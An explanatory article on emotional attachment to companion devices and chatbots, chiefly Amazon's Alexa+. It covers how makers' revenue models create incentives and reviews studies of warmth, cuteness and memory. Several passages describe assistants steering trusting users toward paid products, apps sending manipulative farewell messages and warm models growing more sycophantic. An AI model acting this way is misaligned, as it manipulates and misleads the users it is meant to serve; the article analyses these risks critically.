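# Emotional attachment to companion products whose makers earn from retail, advertising or data

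## Companion products and the companies that make them

A companion product is a device, robot or chatbot that people use, or that its designers meant them to use, for an ongoing social relationship as well as for tasks. The term includes smart speakers, robot pets and chatbot "friends". Some makers rely on product sales or subscriptions. Others earn most of their money from retail or advertising, and use personal data to increase that income. For these companies, a user's conversation with the product can have commercial value separate from its value to the user.

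Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describe every function in the following fictional scene, mostly with the same examples. One evening, a woman tells Alexa+, the current version of Amazon's voice assistant, that her team has lost, and it answers in a sympathetic tone. Her Echo speaker sends a recording of the remark to Amazon's servers, where software turns it into text. She asks where to eat, and the assistant suggests a Thai restaurant because she once mentioned that she likes Thai food. She also asks for recipe ideas. Later, while streaming music, she hears an advertisement for cooking utensils, and she could order a pan immediately with her default payment settings.

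The same device offers sympathy and sells pans, and Amazon is open about that. The claim that the sympathy helps to sell the pans is much stronger and needs its own evidence.

### What the terms mean

Whether something counts as a companion product depends partly on the user. An Echo is one for a widower who chats with it over breakfast, but not in any useful sense for someone who only sets timers with it.

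Attachment means an emotional bond with the product. An attached person seeks the product out, confides in it and misses it when it is gone, like a child who can't settle because the robot dog is away for repair. Emotional reliance means regularly turning to the product for comfort or company, whether or not this does the person any good. An example is someone who talks to a chatbot every night after work. Attachment and reliance often go together, but people may rely on a chatbot every day without being attached to it, and would happily swap it for a rival.

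A dark pattern is a design that gets users to do something that serves the maker and that they would not otherwise choose. A familiar example is a subscription page with a big, bright button for keeping the plan and a cancel link in small grey type. The definition is hard to apply because outsiders rarely know what a user would have chosen. A companion product's warm voice is not a dark pattern merely because its maker profits from that warmth.

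### Speakers, robots and chatbots

Smart speakers are the companion products most likely to be in a home already, and people often buy them for mundane reasons. The New Yorker's *When A.I. is a member of the family* (2026) describes a mother, Roschelle, who bought an Alexa when her daughters were five and six because she was going through jumbo packs of sticky notes and wanted reminders. At 8:05 one morning, a voice called Sapphire tells her to leave for the school run. The article's title suggests that such a device can come to seem like part of the family.

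Amazon's executives talk about Alexa in similar terms. A director of the Prime membership programme told Modern Retail (2026) that Alexa is "designed to be there with you all the time". Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, calls the assistant "she" and described it to Fortune (2025) as both a DJ and a personal shopper. Amazon (2026) reported in October that hundreds of millions of customers were using the new Alexa experiences and talking to Alexa two to three times more. These are the company's own figures, and the increase may reflect practical requests, such as recipes, rather than greater attachment.

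Social robots are companion products with a physical body. Paro, a furry robotic seal from Japan, doesn't speak but responds to stroking and sound, and care homes use it with people who have dementia. Sony's Aibo is a robot dog, and Jibo was a tabletop robot with a swivelling head, made by an American startup that later failed. Sprout, a humanoid from the New York company Fauna Robotics, stands 3.5 feet tall and shows emotion with movable eyebrows and lights, according to The Next Web's *Amazon acquires Fauna Robotics and its approachable humanoid Sprout* (2026).

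Companion chatbots have no physical body and run in an app or on a website. Replika gives each user a single persistent partner to name and shape. Character.AI offers a huge number of characters, many written by other users. The difference between these products and smart speakers has narrowed. In January 2026 Amazon gave Alexa+ its own website, which, as Modern Retail noted, brought it into more direct competition with ChatGPT.

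### From wake word to reply

Most talking companions do little of their processing on the device. They depend on the cloud, meaning servers the maker owns or rents, and turning a spoken sentence into a reply takes several stages.

On an Echo, a program in the speaker listens for the acoustic pattern of the wake word, such as "Alexa". According to Amazon, the speaker doesn't store or send audio until it detects that pattern or someone presses a button. It then streams audio to Amazon's servers, where software with more computing power checks the same audio again and ends the stream if it finds no wake word. Amazon calls a mistaken start a false wake, which can happen when someone calls for a person named Alex. Typed chatbot messages go straight to the server without this stage.

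Reid (2025), in *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will now be sent to Amazon*, reported that since 28 March that year, Alexa devices have sent all their recordings to the cloud for processing. The change is narrower than the title suggests, because by Amazon's description the recordings include only what follows a wake word, or a sound mistaken for one. But joining Alexa+ turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible devices, which lets people continue an exchange after saying "Alexa" once.

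The servers transcribe the audio, and a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations, works out a response. Alexa+ uses models from Amazon's Nova family and from the AI company Anthropic, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free for All Prime Members, Expands Access for Non-Members* (2026). Speakers and phones lack the processing power to run large models. Iqbal, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, told WashU that this is why Amazon wants the recordings, but added that other designs would give users more say over what happens to their data.

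A language model does not, by itself, carry anything over from one conversation to the next. Developers usually add memory by storing facts about the user separately. The system then picks whatever seems relevant and adds it to the text that the model receives. For Alexa+, these facts include past orders, songs played and topics discussed. In Amazon's example of a family dinner, the assistant takes into account that one person loves pizza, the daughter is vegetarian and the partner avoids gluten. Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+* explains that the assistant also asks users questions to learn more about them.

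Memory deserves more attention than the other stages because the same stored fact can both foster affection and help sell products. In another example from Amazon, a user asks the Echo to remember a nephew's fifth birthday. A couple of weeks beforehand, the user asks the shopping app for gift ideas, and the assistant suggests building sets and action figures that suit a five-year-old and will arrive on time. Many people would welcome this, but a family detail they shared with a speaker at home then influences what a shop shows them.

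Alexa replies in speech or text, adjusting its tone to the content, or takes an action such as placing an order. Users can delete recordings and transcripts, but Amazon may keep other information, including the products they searched for and whatever they asked Alexa to remember. People might confide in Alexa, but Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* advise them not to share sensitive personal data with it if they don't want the company to use that data for the purposes it lists.

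Paro, a robotic seal, works without the cloud. Its sensors and motors operate inside the seal, and it has no conversations for anyone to store. A companion product does not need the cloud, or even language, but the cloud adds a continuing connection to the maker.

### Where the makers' money comes from

Sorting makers by their main source of income is imprecise because the large ones have several, but it shows who could gain from a user's fondness and how.

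Some makers earn mainly from hardware. Sony charges for both the Aibo robot dog and its cloud plan. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone and appliance company, sells smart speakers that also control its other devices. Luka, the company behind Replika, instead relies on subscriptions from users who want more than the free basic chatbot.

Google, whose main business is advertising, makes smart speakers with its own assistant. Baidu, which built its business on search advertising in China, also makes smart speakers, under the Xiaodu name. Neither company needs speaker owners to buy anything from it directly.

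Retailers' companion products lead more directly to a sale. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group, named its Tmall Genie speaker after one of its shopping sites and let owners order from the site by voice. Amazon's newest example is a $249.99 Echo speaker with a camera. In one sentence of its October announcement, Amazon suggested holding up a board game so that Alexa can explain the rules and letting the camera recognise a box of cereal so that Alexa can help reorder it.

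Data is harder to classify as a source of income. Amazon uses people's exchanges with Alexa to train its models and, when they shop through the assistant, to improve the systems that help customers find products. Nobody pays Amazon for the transcripts in this arrangement, but it benefits later from better products or better-targeted advertisements. None of the makers named here earns its money mainly by selling users' conversations, which would be the clearest case of earning from data.

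Amazon fits under nearly every other heading. It sells the speakers, includes Alexa+ in Prime membership or charges for it separately, carries advertising on the assistant and owns the online shop. This makes it the most useful company to study but also a confusing one, because a change in Alexa that pleases users might increase revenue from any of these sources or from none.

### Amazon's attempts at a home robot

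Amazon has also been trying to put a robot in the home since September 2021, when it introduced Astro, a wheeled machine with a screen for a face. Astro could recognise people, patrol the house and carry small items from room to room. One of its product managers had been working on it for almost five years, according to an interview published by Amazon. The regular price was $1,449.99, or $999.99 for invited buyers during the introductory period, according to International Business Times' *Amazon's $1,450 Home Robot Never Really Took Off* (2026), though The Next Web puts the price at $1,600.

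Amazon sold Astro only by invitation and shipped it to just a few thousand customers, according to a CNBC report relayed by International Business Times. A version that guarded business premises did no better, and Amazon dropped it in July 2024. heise online's *Humanoid robot Sprout for research* attributes the household model's failure to a lack of meaningful things for it to do. That seems fair. Companionship was apparently not enough to sell the robot at that price, although an invitation-only sale is a poor test of demand.

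Amazon also tried to buy iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, for $1.7 billion, but gave up in January 2024 under pressure from regulators in Europe and the United States. Amazon paid a $94 million fee when the deal failed, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Amazon bought Fauna Robotics in March 2026 for an undisclosed price. Rob Cochran and Josh Merel had founded the company two years earlier, and its roughly 50 employees joined Amazon's Personal Robotics Group. *Amazon acquires humanoid developer Fauna Robotics* (Wessling, 2026) quotes a statement from an Amazon spokesperson citing the company's experience of "earning customer trust in the home through our retail and devices businesses". The wording is standard corporate language, but it connects customer trust in the home with Amazon's retail business.

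Fauna sold Sprout for $50,000 to research laboratories and developers, who had to build their own applications for it, so it was not yet a consumer companion. Disney was an early customer, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *Amazon buys Fauna Robotics, maker of the Sprout humanoid robot* (2026). Sprout does have several features that a companion would need. TTNews' *Amazon Buys Fauna Robotics in Push Toward Consumer Humanoids* reports that the robot answers to its name, holds back-and-forth conversations, gives high fives and forms memories over time. The article also reports that Amazon had not yet worked out how to market the technology to consumers.

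By November 2026, Amazon was hiring for what it called a "new-to-world robot product", according to job listings found by CNBC. The robot would be able to get around a changing household and operate independently alongside a family. Another listing sought people to help make robots that are useful and enjoyable to interact with. *Amazon Assembles a New Home Robot Team After Astro* (Qureshi, 2026) noted that Amazon had moved Astro staff to work with the Fauna team, while Fauna continued to sell Sprout to researchers and developers. Amazon has not disclosed what the new robot will look like, what it will do or when it will go on sale. Until it does, evidence on how people bond with a retailer's companion product has to come mostly from Alexa, and evidence on robots mostly from makers that are not retailers.

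## How the maker's revenue changes what it gains from attachment

A company that earns its money by selling hardware is paid before the buyer becomes attached to the product. Attachment still helps it a little, since attached owners recommend the product and may replace it when it breaks. A company gains more from attachment when it sells the device cheaply and expects to earn from what the owner does with it afterwards. It then needs the owner to keep using the device, and attachment that has this effect is worth money for years.

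Economists call it a cross-subsidy when a company sells one product cheaply or at a loss to raise its income from another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a retailer loses $20 on each speaker it sells, then earns an extra $5 profit from the owner's shopping each year the speaker is in use. The retailer breaks even after four years. If the owner puts the speaker in a drawer after one year, the retailer has lost $15.

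### Alexa's losses and the price of Alexa+

Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in EMARKETER's *Amazon eyes ads and subscriptions to monetize Alexa+*. Alexa's share of the loss is unclear because the figure also covers products such as Kindle e-readers and Fire TV sticks. The loss also doesn't prove that subsidizing speakers brought in revenue elsewhere. Amazon may have sold them cheaply in the hope that customers would shop more, then found that customers mostly used them to set kitchen timers.

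Amazon now charges $19.99 a month for Alexa+ on its own but includes it at no extra charge with Prime, its subscription for fast delivery and video. Hively noted in October, in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (2026), that Prime members can use the assistant on Echo devices, tablets, the app and the web. In Japan, Amazon will charge 3,000 yen a month once a free early-access period ends, again with no extra charge for Prime members, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026).

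This bundle gives Amazon a way to earn from attachment without selling anything through the speaker. Someone who has grown fond of Alexa+ would have to pay $19.99 a month to keep it after cancelling Prime. How many people keep Prime for that reason is unknown. The nearest figure is about joining. Customer Experience Dive (2026) reported from Amazon's July earnings call that shoppers who try Alexa+ join Prime at a nearly 25% higher rate. But those shoppers chose to try Alexa+, and people curious about it may already have been more likely to join Prime.

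### Advertising in longer conversations

On an earnings call in July 2025, an analyst from the investment bank Evercore asked Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, how Alexa+ might pay off through greater engagement, advertising or extra retail sales per household. According to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2025), Jassy first cited people buying Alexa devices and shopping through them. He expected that as users had more "multi turn conversations", meaning back-and-forth exchanges, advertising could help them discover products and also serve as "a lever to drive revenue". He could also imagine a further subscription charge.

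Chief executives rarely describe this incentive themselves, as Amazon's Andy Jassy did. However, he spoke only of opportunities "over time", which EMARKETER reported as a plan to put advertisements in the assistant. He also didn't mention affection. A user may have a long conversation out of loneliness or to choose a dishwasher, and Amazon could sell advertising in either case.

Amazon's advertising revenue was $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 11% more than a year earlier, and $78.0 billion over twelve months, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11% after Prime Day moves*. Growth had been 26% in the previous quarter, but that quarter gained revenue from the Prime Day sale, which Amazon had moved from July to June in most large countries. Amazon can afford to keep funding Alexa through losses, since the devices business's reported losses for 2017 to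 2021 equal about four months of advertising revenue at the current rate.

Advertising also brings Amazon more revenue than membership does. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon took in $17.7 billion from advertising and $12.6 billion from subscriptions, according to TheWrap's *Amazon Ad Revenue Rises 24% to $17.7 Billion in Q3*. For the same quarter of 2026, Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $10.3 billion from the two segments that contain its shops and its advertising. Advertising revenue was nearly twice that. Revenue isn't profit, but an advertisement costs far less to deliver than a parcel, so advertising probably supplies a good part of those segments' operating income.

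None of these figures is for Alexa alone. Amazon's advertising total includes ads in its shop, on Prime Video and on other companies' sites. The share from ads heard through a speaker could be substantial or close to nothing.

The figures on use are harder to interpret. In January 2026, Amazon said that Alexa+ had brought three times the purchases. In October, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reported that more than 400 million customers had used Alexa for Shopping within a year, and that American users spent 50% more per order than other customers. According to PPC Land, Amazon had created Alexa for Shopping in May by merging Alexa+ with Rufus, the chatbot in its shopping app. The 400 million therefore includes people who only typed a question into the app and have no relationship with Alexa.

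The 50% gap compares people who chose to use the assistant with people who didn't. Someone furnishing a flat has more reason to ask for help than someone buying toothpaste, and would have spent more anyway. Jassy made a stronger claim in 2025, when he said Rufus was on track to add more than $10 billion a year in sales, according to PYMNTS's *Jassy Bets Big on AI Agents as AWS Surges 22%*. To be confident of a figure like that, Amazon would need to withhold the assistant from a random group of customers and compare their spending with other customers'. It would need another experiment to measure how much customers' attachment to the assistant adds to sales.

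### What each kind of income encourages

A maker that earns from subscriptions gains when users renew. Its interests largely match the user's, because people cancel things that bore or annoy them and the maker doesn't need to sell them other products. Long conversations don't in themselves benefit the maker, since it pays for the computing power used in each reply while the fee stays the same. By a rough calculation, its ideal customer pays every month and seldom talks. The maker's and user's interests conflict when the user would be better off leaving. For example, a man who has started seeing his friends again may no longer need his chatbot, but the maker loses revenue if he cancels. Some companion apps send manipulative farewell messages to people who try to log off.

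Bundling Alexa+ with Prime weakens Amazon's incentive to make the assistant worth paying for. A member who dislikes Alexa+ can't stop paying for it without also giving up fast delivery, so Amazon learns little from renewals about whether the assistant is any good.

A maker that earns from advertising has a reason to want longer conversations, because they give it more chances to place advertisements and more hints about what the user might buy. Maker and user both want the conversation to be pleasant, and neither wants advertisements for things the user would never buy, but they may disagree about when the conversation should stop. For someone who can't sleep, a short, kind reply and then silence might be best, and that leaves no room for an advertisement. Speech limits how much advertising a maker can add, because a spoken advertisement has to interrupt the conversation, while one on a screen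 can appear beside it. EMARKETER warned that such interruptions could put people off Alexa+ altogether.

Advertisers also pay for precise targeting. On the 2025 call Jassy promoted Amazon's "trillions of proprietary browsing, shopping, and streaming signals" as a way to reach the right people. He did not list conversations with Alexa, though these could reveal things advertisers would value knowing, such as a new baby or a bad back.

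A retailer earns when the user buys something, and earns more on some goods than on others. Up to a point this suits the user too, since customers return pans that warp and satisfied buyers order again. But a retailer has little commercial reason to build an assistant that says the old pan is fine. It also has a commercial reason to rank or recommend its own goods above rivals', which is called self-preferencing. The law firm DLA Piper's *“I, Robot” and “I, Consumer”* (2026) gives the example of an owner who asks a home robot which vacuum cleaner works best, when ownership links or other incentives may influence the answer. The firm adds that owners may trust a humanlike robot more than its commercial design justifies. The firm is warning of a risk and did no testing, but the mechanism is plausible.

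The problem can arise even if Amazon has no pan brand of its own. Amazon collects fees from independent sellers and sells them advertising, so it can earn different amounts from two nearly identical pans. These sellers accounted for 62% of the units sold on Amazon in the second quarter of 2025, according to the *Earnings call transcript*.

A second opinion would limit the damage, but Amazon has made one harder to get. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, a Meta AI agent that can shop for users, from its site. Constantin reported that Jassy told analysts in October that outside agents were still no more convenient than going to a retailer directly, and that he expected Alexa for Shopping to be the main agent people use to shop at Amazon. He pointed out that Amazon's assistant already has a customer's purchase history, address and payment details. He may well be right about convenience, but the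 block keeps out an assistant whose maker has no stake in Amazon's more profitable listings. Meta is an advertising company, though, and has interests of its own.

A maker that can use owners' data has a reason to encourage disclosure, even when no sale follows that day. In October 2026, Amazon announced a new version of Bee, a wearable device that stores what matters from its owner's conversations and produces summaries and reminders (Amazon, 2026). Owners can connect it to Alexa+, and to Amazon.com for personalised shopping. Amazon says that Bee processes audio in real time and then deletes it, which protects against leaked recordings. But the reminders and insights have to be kept after the audio is deleted to be of any use, and a summary is more convenient than a recording for working out what to sell someone.

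Users benefit from disclosing information when the product needs it to do its job. A reminder to buy a nephew's present requires only a date, but people who trust a companion also tell it personal details, such as that they and the nephew's mother are no longer speaking. A maker with a shop and an advertising business has more ways to earn from such details than one that relies on subscriptions.

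### When steering would pay

Steering means guiding a user toward a product because it pays the maker or a sponsor, and not because it suits the user best. A maker that is able to steer might still lose money by it, if enough users notice and leave. A small model shows what the answer depends on. It is illustrative, and the numbers in it are invented. The maker gains by steering a sale when

**g > d × c × L**

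Here g is the extra margin on a steered sale, d is the chance that the user notices, c is the chance that a user who has noticed will leave, and L is what that customer is worth to the maker. The right-hand side is the expected cost, because the maker loses L only if the user both notices and leaves.

In one example, the maker gains $4 from each steered sale (g), the user has a 15% chance of noticing the steering (d), and the maker loses $200 if the user leaves (L). If a fifth of the users who notice leave (c = 0.2), the expected cost is $6, so the maker loses an average of $2 on each steered sale. If only a tenth leave, the expected cost falls to $3 and the maker gains an average of $1.

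Attachment may lower c in this way, since people forgive a friend more readily than a shop. It may also raise L, because an attached customer stays longer and perhaps buys more. If L doubles to $400 while c stays at 0.1, the expected cost is $6 again and steering loses money. Attachment could also lower d, the chance of noticing, because a trusting user may not compare prices. If d halves as well, steering is profitable again.

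| User | d | c | L | Expected cost | Maker's result per steered sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not attached | 0.15 | 0.2 | $200 | $6 | Loses $2 |
| More forgiving | 0.15 | 0.1 | $200 | $3 | Gains $1 |
| More forgiving and more valuable | 0.15 | 0.1 | $400 | $6 | Loses $2 |
| Also less likely to notice | 0.075 | 0.1 | $400 | $3 | Gains $1 |

With g and d fixed at $4 and 0.15, steering pays only while c × L stays below about $26.67. Attachment therefore makes steering more tempting if it reduces the chance of leaving by a larger factor than it increases the customer's value. Whether it does is an empirical question, and researchers have so far made more progress in measuring how often assistants steer and how often people notice.

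The extra margin of $4 is probably too high. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's North American segment made $8.7 billion in operating income on $112.9 billion of sales, or about $3.85 on a $50 order. A $4 gain would roughly double the profit on such an order. With an extra margin of $1, and d and L as in the first row, steering is profitable only if fewer than about 3% of the users who notice it leave. A maker with thin margins, whose customers have alternatives, has good reason not to steer them.

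More worryingly, a maker may profit from steering only its most attached users even when steering everybody would lose money. Suppose c is 0.05 for the more attached half of users and 0.35 for the other half. The average is still 0.2, and steering everybody still loses $2 a sale. But if the maker can tell the two groups apart and steers only the first, it gains $2.50 a sale after an expected cost of $1.50. Conversation data might be good enough for that, in which case the users who trusted the product most would get the worst recommendations.

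How much a maker loses when a user leaves also depends on what else the user gives up. A user who becomes unhappy with Alexa may unplug the speaker but keep buying from Amazon, which then loses only whatever the speaker added. The user may also cancel Prime in disgust, and Amazon then loses far more. A maker whose only product is the companion loses all its revenue from a user who leaves.

### Reputation, cheap devices and welcome offers

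The model so far considers only the user being steered, so it leaves out the damage to the maker's reputation. A user who notices the steering may tell a journalist or a regulator. If each discovery costs the maker a further $10 in lost trust and legal trouble, the expected cost in the second row of the table rises from $3 to $4.50, and steering is no longer profitable. But the maker bears this cost only when somebody notices, so reputation protects users well against crude steering but poorly against subtle steering.

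Amazon's finance chief, Brian Olsavsky, made the reputational argument to investors in 2025, when he called putting customers first "the only reliable way to create lasting value for our shareholders". Executives are expected to say this on earnings calls, but Amazon's pricing gives the claim some support. In July 2026, according to VectorShift's transcript, Olsavsky cited the research firm Profitero's finding that Amazon's prices were on average 14% below other retailers'. Customers can easily compare prices, and Amazon competes hard on them. It is much harder to check whether an assistant recommended the best pan, so a good record on price is only weak evidence about recommendations.

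A cross-subsidy can also be a good deal for the buyer. If Amazon sold speakers below cost, its shareholders paid part of the cost for people who used them only as timers or only for company. Someone who can't afford a monthly fee for a chatbot might especially welcome that. It is unclear how far the bargain continues now that Amazon charges $99.99 for the newest Echo Dot.

Some offers are welcome. A man who tells his companion that the dog food has run out may be glad to have more by the evening. If the brand that paid to be suggested is also the one that suits his dog best, the payment has done him no harm. A reasonable test is whether he would still want the suggestion if he knew who had paid for it.

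Finally, a company that sells neither goods nor advertising can still profit from users' dependence on its companion. Luka earns money when Replika users keep subscribing, and unlike Amazon, it can't make up for a cancelled subscription by selling the former user other goods. In this respect, a subscription company may have more reason than Amazon to encourage emotional reliance. Attached users are also poorly placed to refuse a price rise. The advantage of a subscription company for users is limited to its having less to gain from their other purchases.

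## Design features that create attachment

Much of a user's fondness for a companion product takes little effort from the maker to create, because people respond socially to machines that show even simple social cues, such as a name, a voice or the word "I".

### Why people treat machines as company

Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues showed in the 1990s that people respond socially even to ordinary computers, an idea researchers call "computers are social actors". People preferred computers that displayed flattering messages, and they cooperated more with a computer on their own colour team, according to *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*. They also liked a computer better when it praised other computers than when it praised itself. According to *Computers as Bad Social Actors* (Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek, 2024), Reeves and Nass thought people did this mindlessly, following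 the manners they use with other people without any belief that would justify it. If they were right, knowing that Alexa is software does little to protect a user from becoming attached to it.

However, Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original study and found that people no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. The effect may hold only for new technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that it will hold for chatbots, which are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer could. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes another possibility, that with experience people learn separate habits for dealing with machines and stop applying the ones they use with humans. A child who grows up with a talking speaker might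 then feel no more attached to it than to other household appliances.

### Cute and helpless robots

The zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed in 1943 that certain infant features, including a large head, big eyes and chubby cheeks, prompt adults to care for the infant. He called this set of features the baby schema. Toy designers have used it for decades, and robot designers now use it too.

Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues (2026), in *The 'Aww' Factor*, used pictures of 251 robots to study how people respond to cuteness. One group of 156 people rated how cute each robot was and what emotions it stirred. A separate group of 152 rated how much they would like to look after, help or protect it. Cuter robots drew more positive emotion (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match) and a stronger wish to care for them (0.77). Because different people rated cuteness and caring, the second correlation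 can't come from individuals who give everything high ratings. Robots that looked younger seemed cuter, but looking human made no detectable difference.

These are correlations between averages, and individual raters agreed little about which robots were cute. Wanting to look after a robot in a photograph is also very different from missing it when it is gone. Feng and colleagues, whose experiment Perugia and colleagues review, came closer to real behaviour by filming people with faceless robotic plush toys for a minute each. A childlike shape and an infantile voice led people to give more care, although further increases in realism had a diminishing effect.

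The effect may not last. In the same review, Maeiro and colleagues found that cuteness raised people's initial interest in a robot but did not lead them to accept it. Acceptance depended on whether they thought the robot was useful, so cuteness probably persuades more people to buy a robot than to keep using it.

Helplessness adds to a companion robot's appeal. Cherie Lacey and Catherine Caudwell, of Victoria University of Wellington, wrote in The Conversation in 2017 that the makers of home robots such as Jibo and Kuri had deliberately limited them. Some had no limbs, some couldn't speak and some couldn't move. They argued that such weakness invites owners to adopt the robot into the family and makes them feel in charge. Their claim that engineers could easily have built a home robot that did everything greatly overestimated the robotics of 2017, since robot arms are expensive and break.

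Designers also have a more innocent reason to make robots cute. The roboticist Brian Scassellati explained in Every Goddamn Day's *Cute robots get used to them* (2016) that cuteness keeps expectations low, since people don't expect a puppy to re-shelve books. A machine can also be endearing by accident. iRobot made the Roomba round so that it wouldn't get stuck in corners, but its plaintive chirp when trapped behind a sofa leg still affects customers, according to The Next Web's *Why being cute improves a robot's functions* (2018).

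### A humanlike voice

A spoken companion can convey emotion, suggest a gender and pause as if thinking. The evidence that this makes it more endearing than a typed one is weaker than the evidence for cuteness. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports a randomised trial by Fang and colleagues in which text was the most emotionally engaging format and drew the most self-disclosure.

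A voice seems to avoid a problem that robots with bodies have, which is that people often find a nearly human face or body unsettling. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) notes that this effect, known as the uncanny valley, is less pronounced with voice and text. It also found that humanlike traits raised both engagement and trust, and warned that some of the trust was misplaced. A smart speaker's voice may help mainly by being practical. Someone with wet hands can talk to the speaker while cooking, so it has more chances in a day to become familiar.

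### Warm replies

The best evidence on warmth comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran two randomised trials with 3,534 British adults. They varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted closeness with the user.

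They did it with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers that alter the numbers before the model chooses its next word. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to the activations at one layer pushes every reply toward a particular trait:

**h′ = h + λv**

Here h is the original activations, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. A positive λ makes it more relationship-seeking, and a negative λ makes it colder and more formal.

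To find v, the researchers collected about 16,000 examples that paired a reply seeking closeness with one avoiding it. The warm replies used humour, claimed feelings and experiences, shared personal details and showed interest in the user. Training adjusted v until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. The researchers then applied v to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B at five strengths from −1 to +1. They used v because users can override an instruction to be friendly. In simulated tests, requests to change style shifted the score of a model instructed to be friendly by about four points on a ten-point scale, but shifted that of a model steered with v by less than a quarter of a point.

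In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned a dose, conversations about either personal matters or British policy, and a model that either did or didn't remember earlier sessions. In the other trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

| Outcome in the four-week trial | Relationship-seeking doses compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
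|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
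| Social health | +0.04 (no clear difference) |

Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. The two usually go together, but people with addictions can go on wanting what they no longer much enjoy. Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this split. People rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. The feeling of being understood also declined, while sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew in every group, and faster with warmer models.

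"Liking less" could mislead, because the warm models were still more engaging than the cold ones after a month. Based on the study's slopes, the warm models lost about 3 points over the month while the cold models gained nearly 4, so slightly more than half of the gap's narrowing came from people liking the cold models more. Sadness also rose mostly in the last week, as would be expected when participants were about to lose the model.

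The researchers also sorted people by their individual trends, and 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less. This figure includes people who had relationship-avoiding models. About a quarter of people would have shown this pattern by chance if liking and wanting had each been as likely to rise as to fall, independently of one another. Comparing the models is more informative: for every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more showed the pattern. Companion chatbots usually combine warmth with personal conversation. Among people who had that combination, one more in every 11 showed the pattern than among people who discussed politics with relationship-avoiding models.

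Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and demand for future companionship all peaked at moderate warmth (λ = +0.5) and were lower at +1. People seem put off when a chatbot gushes or claims too much of a life of its own. A maker that wanted attached users would therefore aim for moderate warmth. The industry was already close to that level. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models became more relationship-seeking each year, with the median 2025 model equivalent to λ = +0.28.

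Warm models slightly improved people's mood just after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on the combined measures of depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who argued about policy. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, too small for most people to notice in themselves.

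Participants were paid £12 an hour to talk to a model they hadn't chosen, so the trial is weak evidence about people who seek out a companion themselves. It also can't show which part of the model's warmth caused the effects, because the steering vector changed humour, claimed feelings and self-disclosure all at once. Flattery may be one part. The model's score on a test of sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them, rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The results may not hold in other countries either. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) found in experiments across several countries that humanlike design changed engagement and trust only in some groups of users.

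Even so, this is strong evidence that a maker can adjust attachment through the model's manner alone, without making the product any more helpful.

### Memory of shared history

Memory had surprisingly little effect in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, although makers promote it heavily. The model with memory received summaries of earlier conversations, including facts about the user, their emotions and advice it had already given. Participants noticed the difference, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, against 33 for the version without memory. They saw it as slightly more of a friend, by 3 points, but memory had no clear effect on most other outcomes.

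Warmth alone may give people some sense of being remembered. Among people whose model remembered nothing, those with relationship-seeking models rated its memory of them 13 points higher than the others did. Four weeks of short chats is also a weak test of shared history. A family that has used a speaker for six years, through a house move and a funeral, has more history with it than a month-long experiment could create.

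### Self-disclosure and the "AI" label

People usually grow closer by taking turns revealing things about themselves. A chatbot has nothing to reveal, but it can make something up. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (2026), Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues tested whether made-up disclosures also create closeness. They gave 492 German university students a 15-minute exercise that psychologists designed to make strangers feel close.

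Each student typed answers to a series of questions and, after each one, read a partner's answer. Some questions were small talk and others were "deep talk", such as one about a most treasured memory. The partner's answers had all been prepared in advance and came either from six real students or from six fictional students that Google's PaLM 2 model had invented. Afterwards, participants chose one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles to show how close they felt to their partner.

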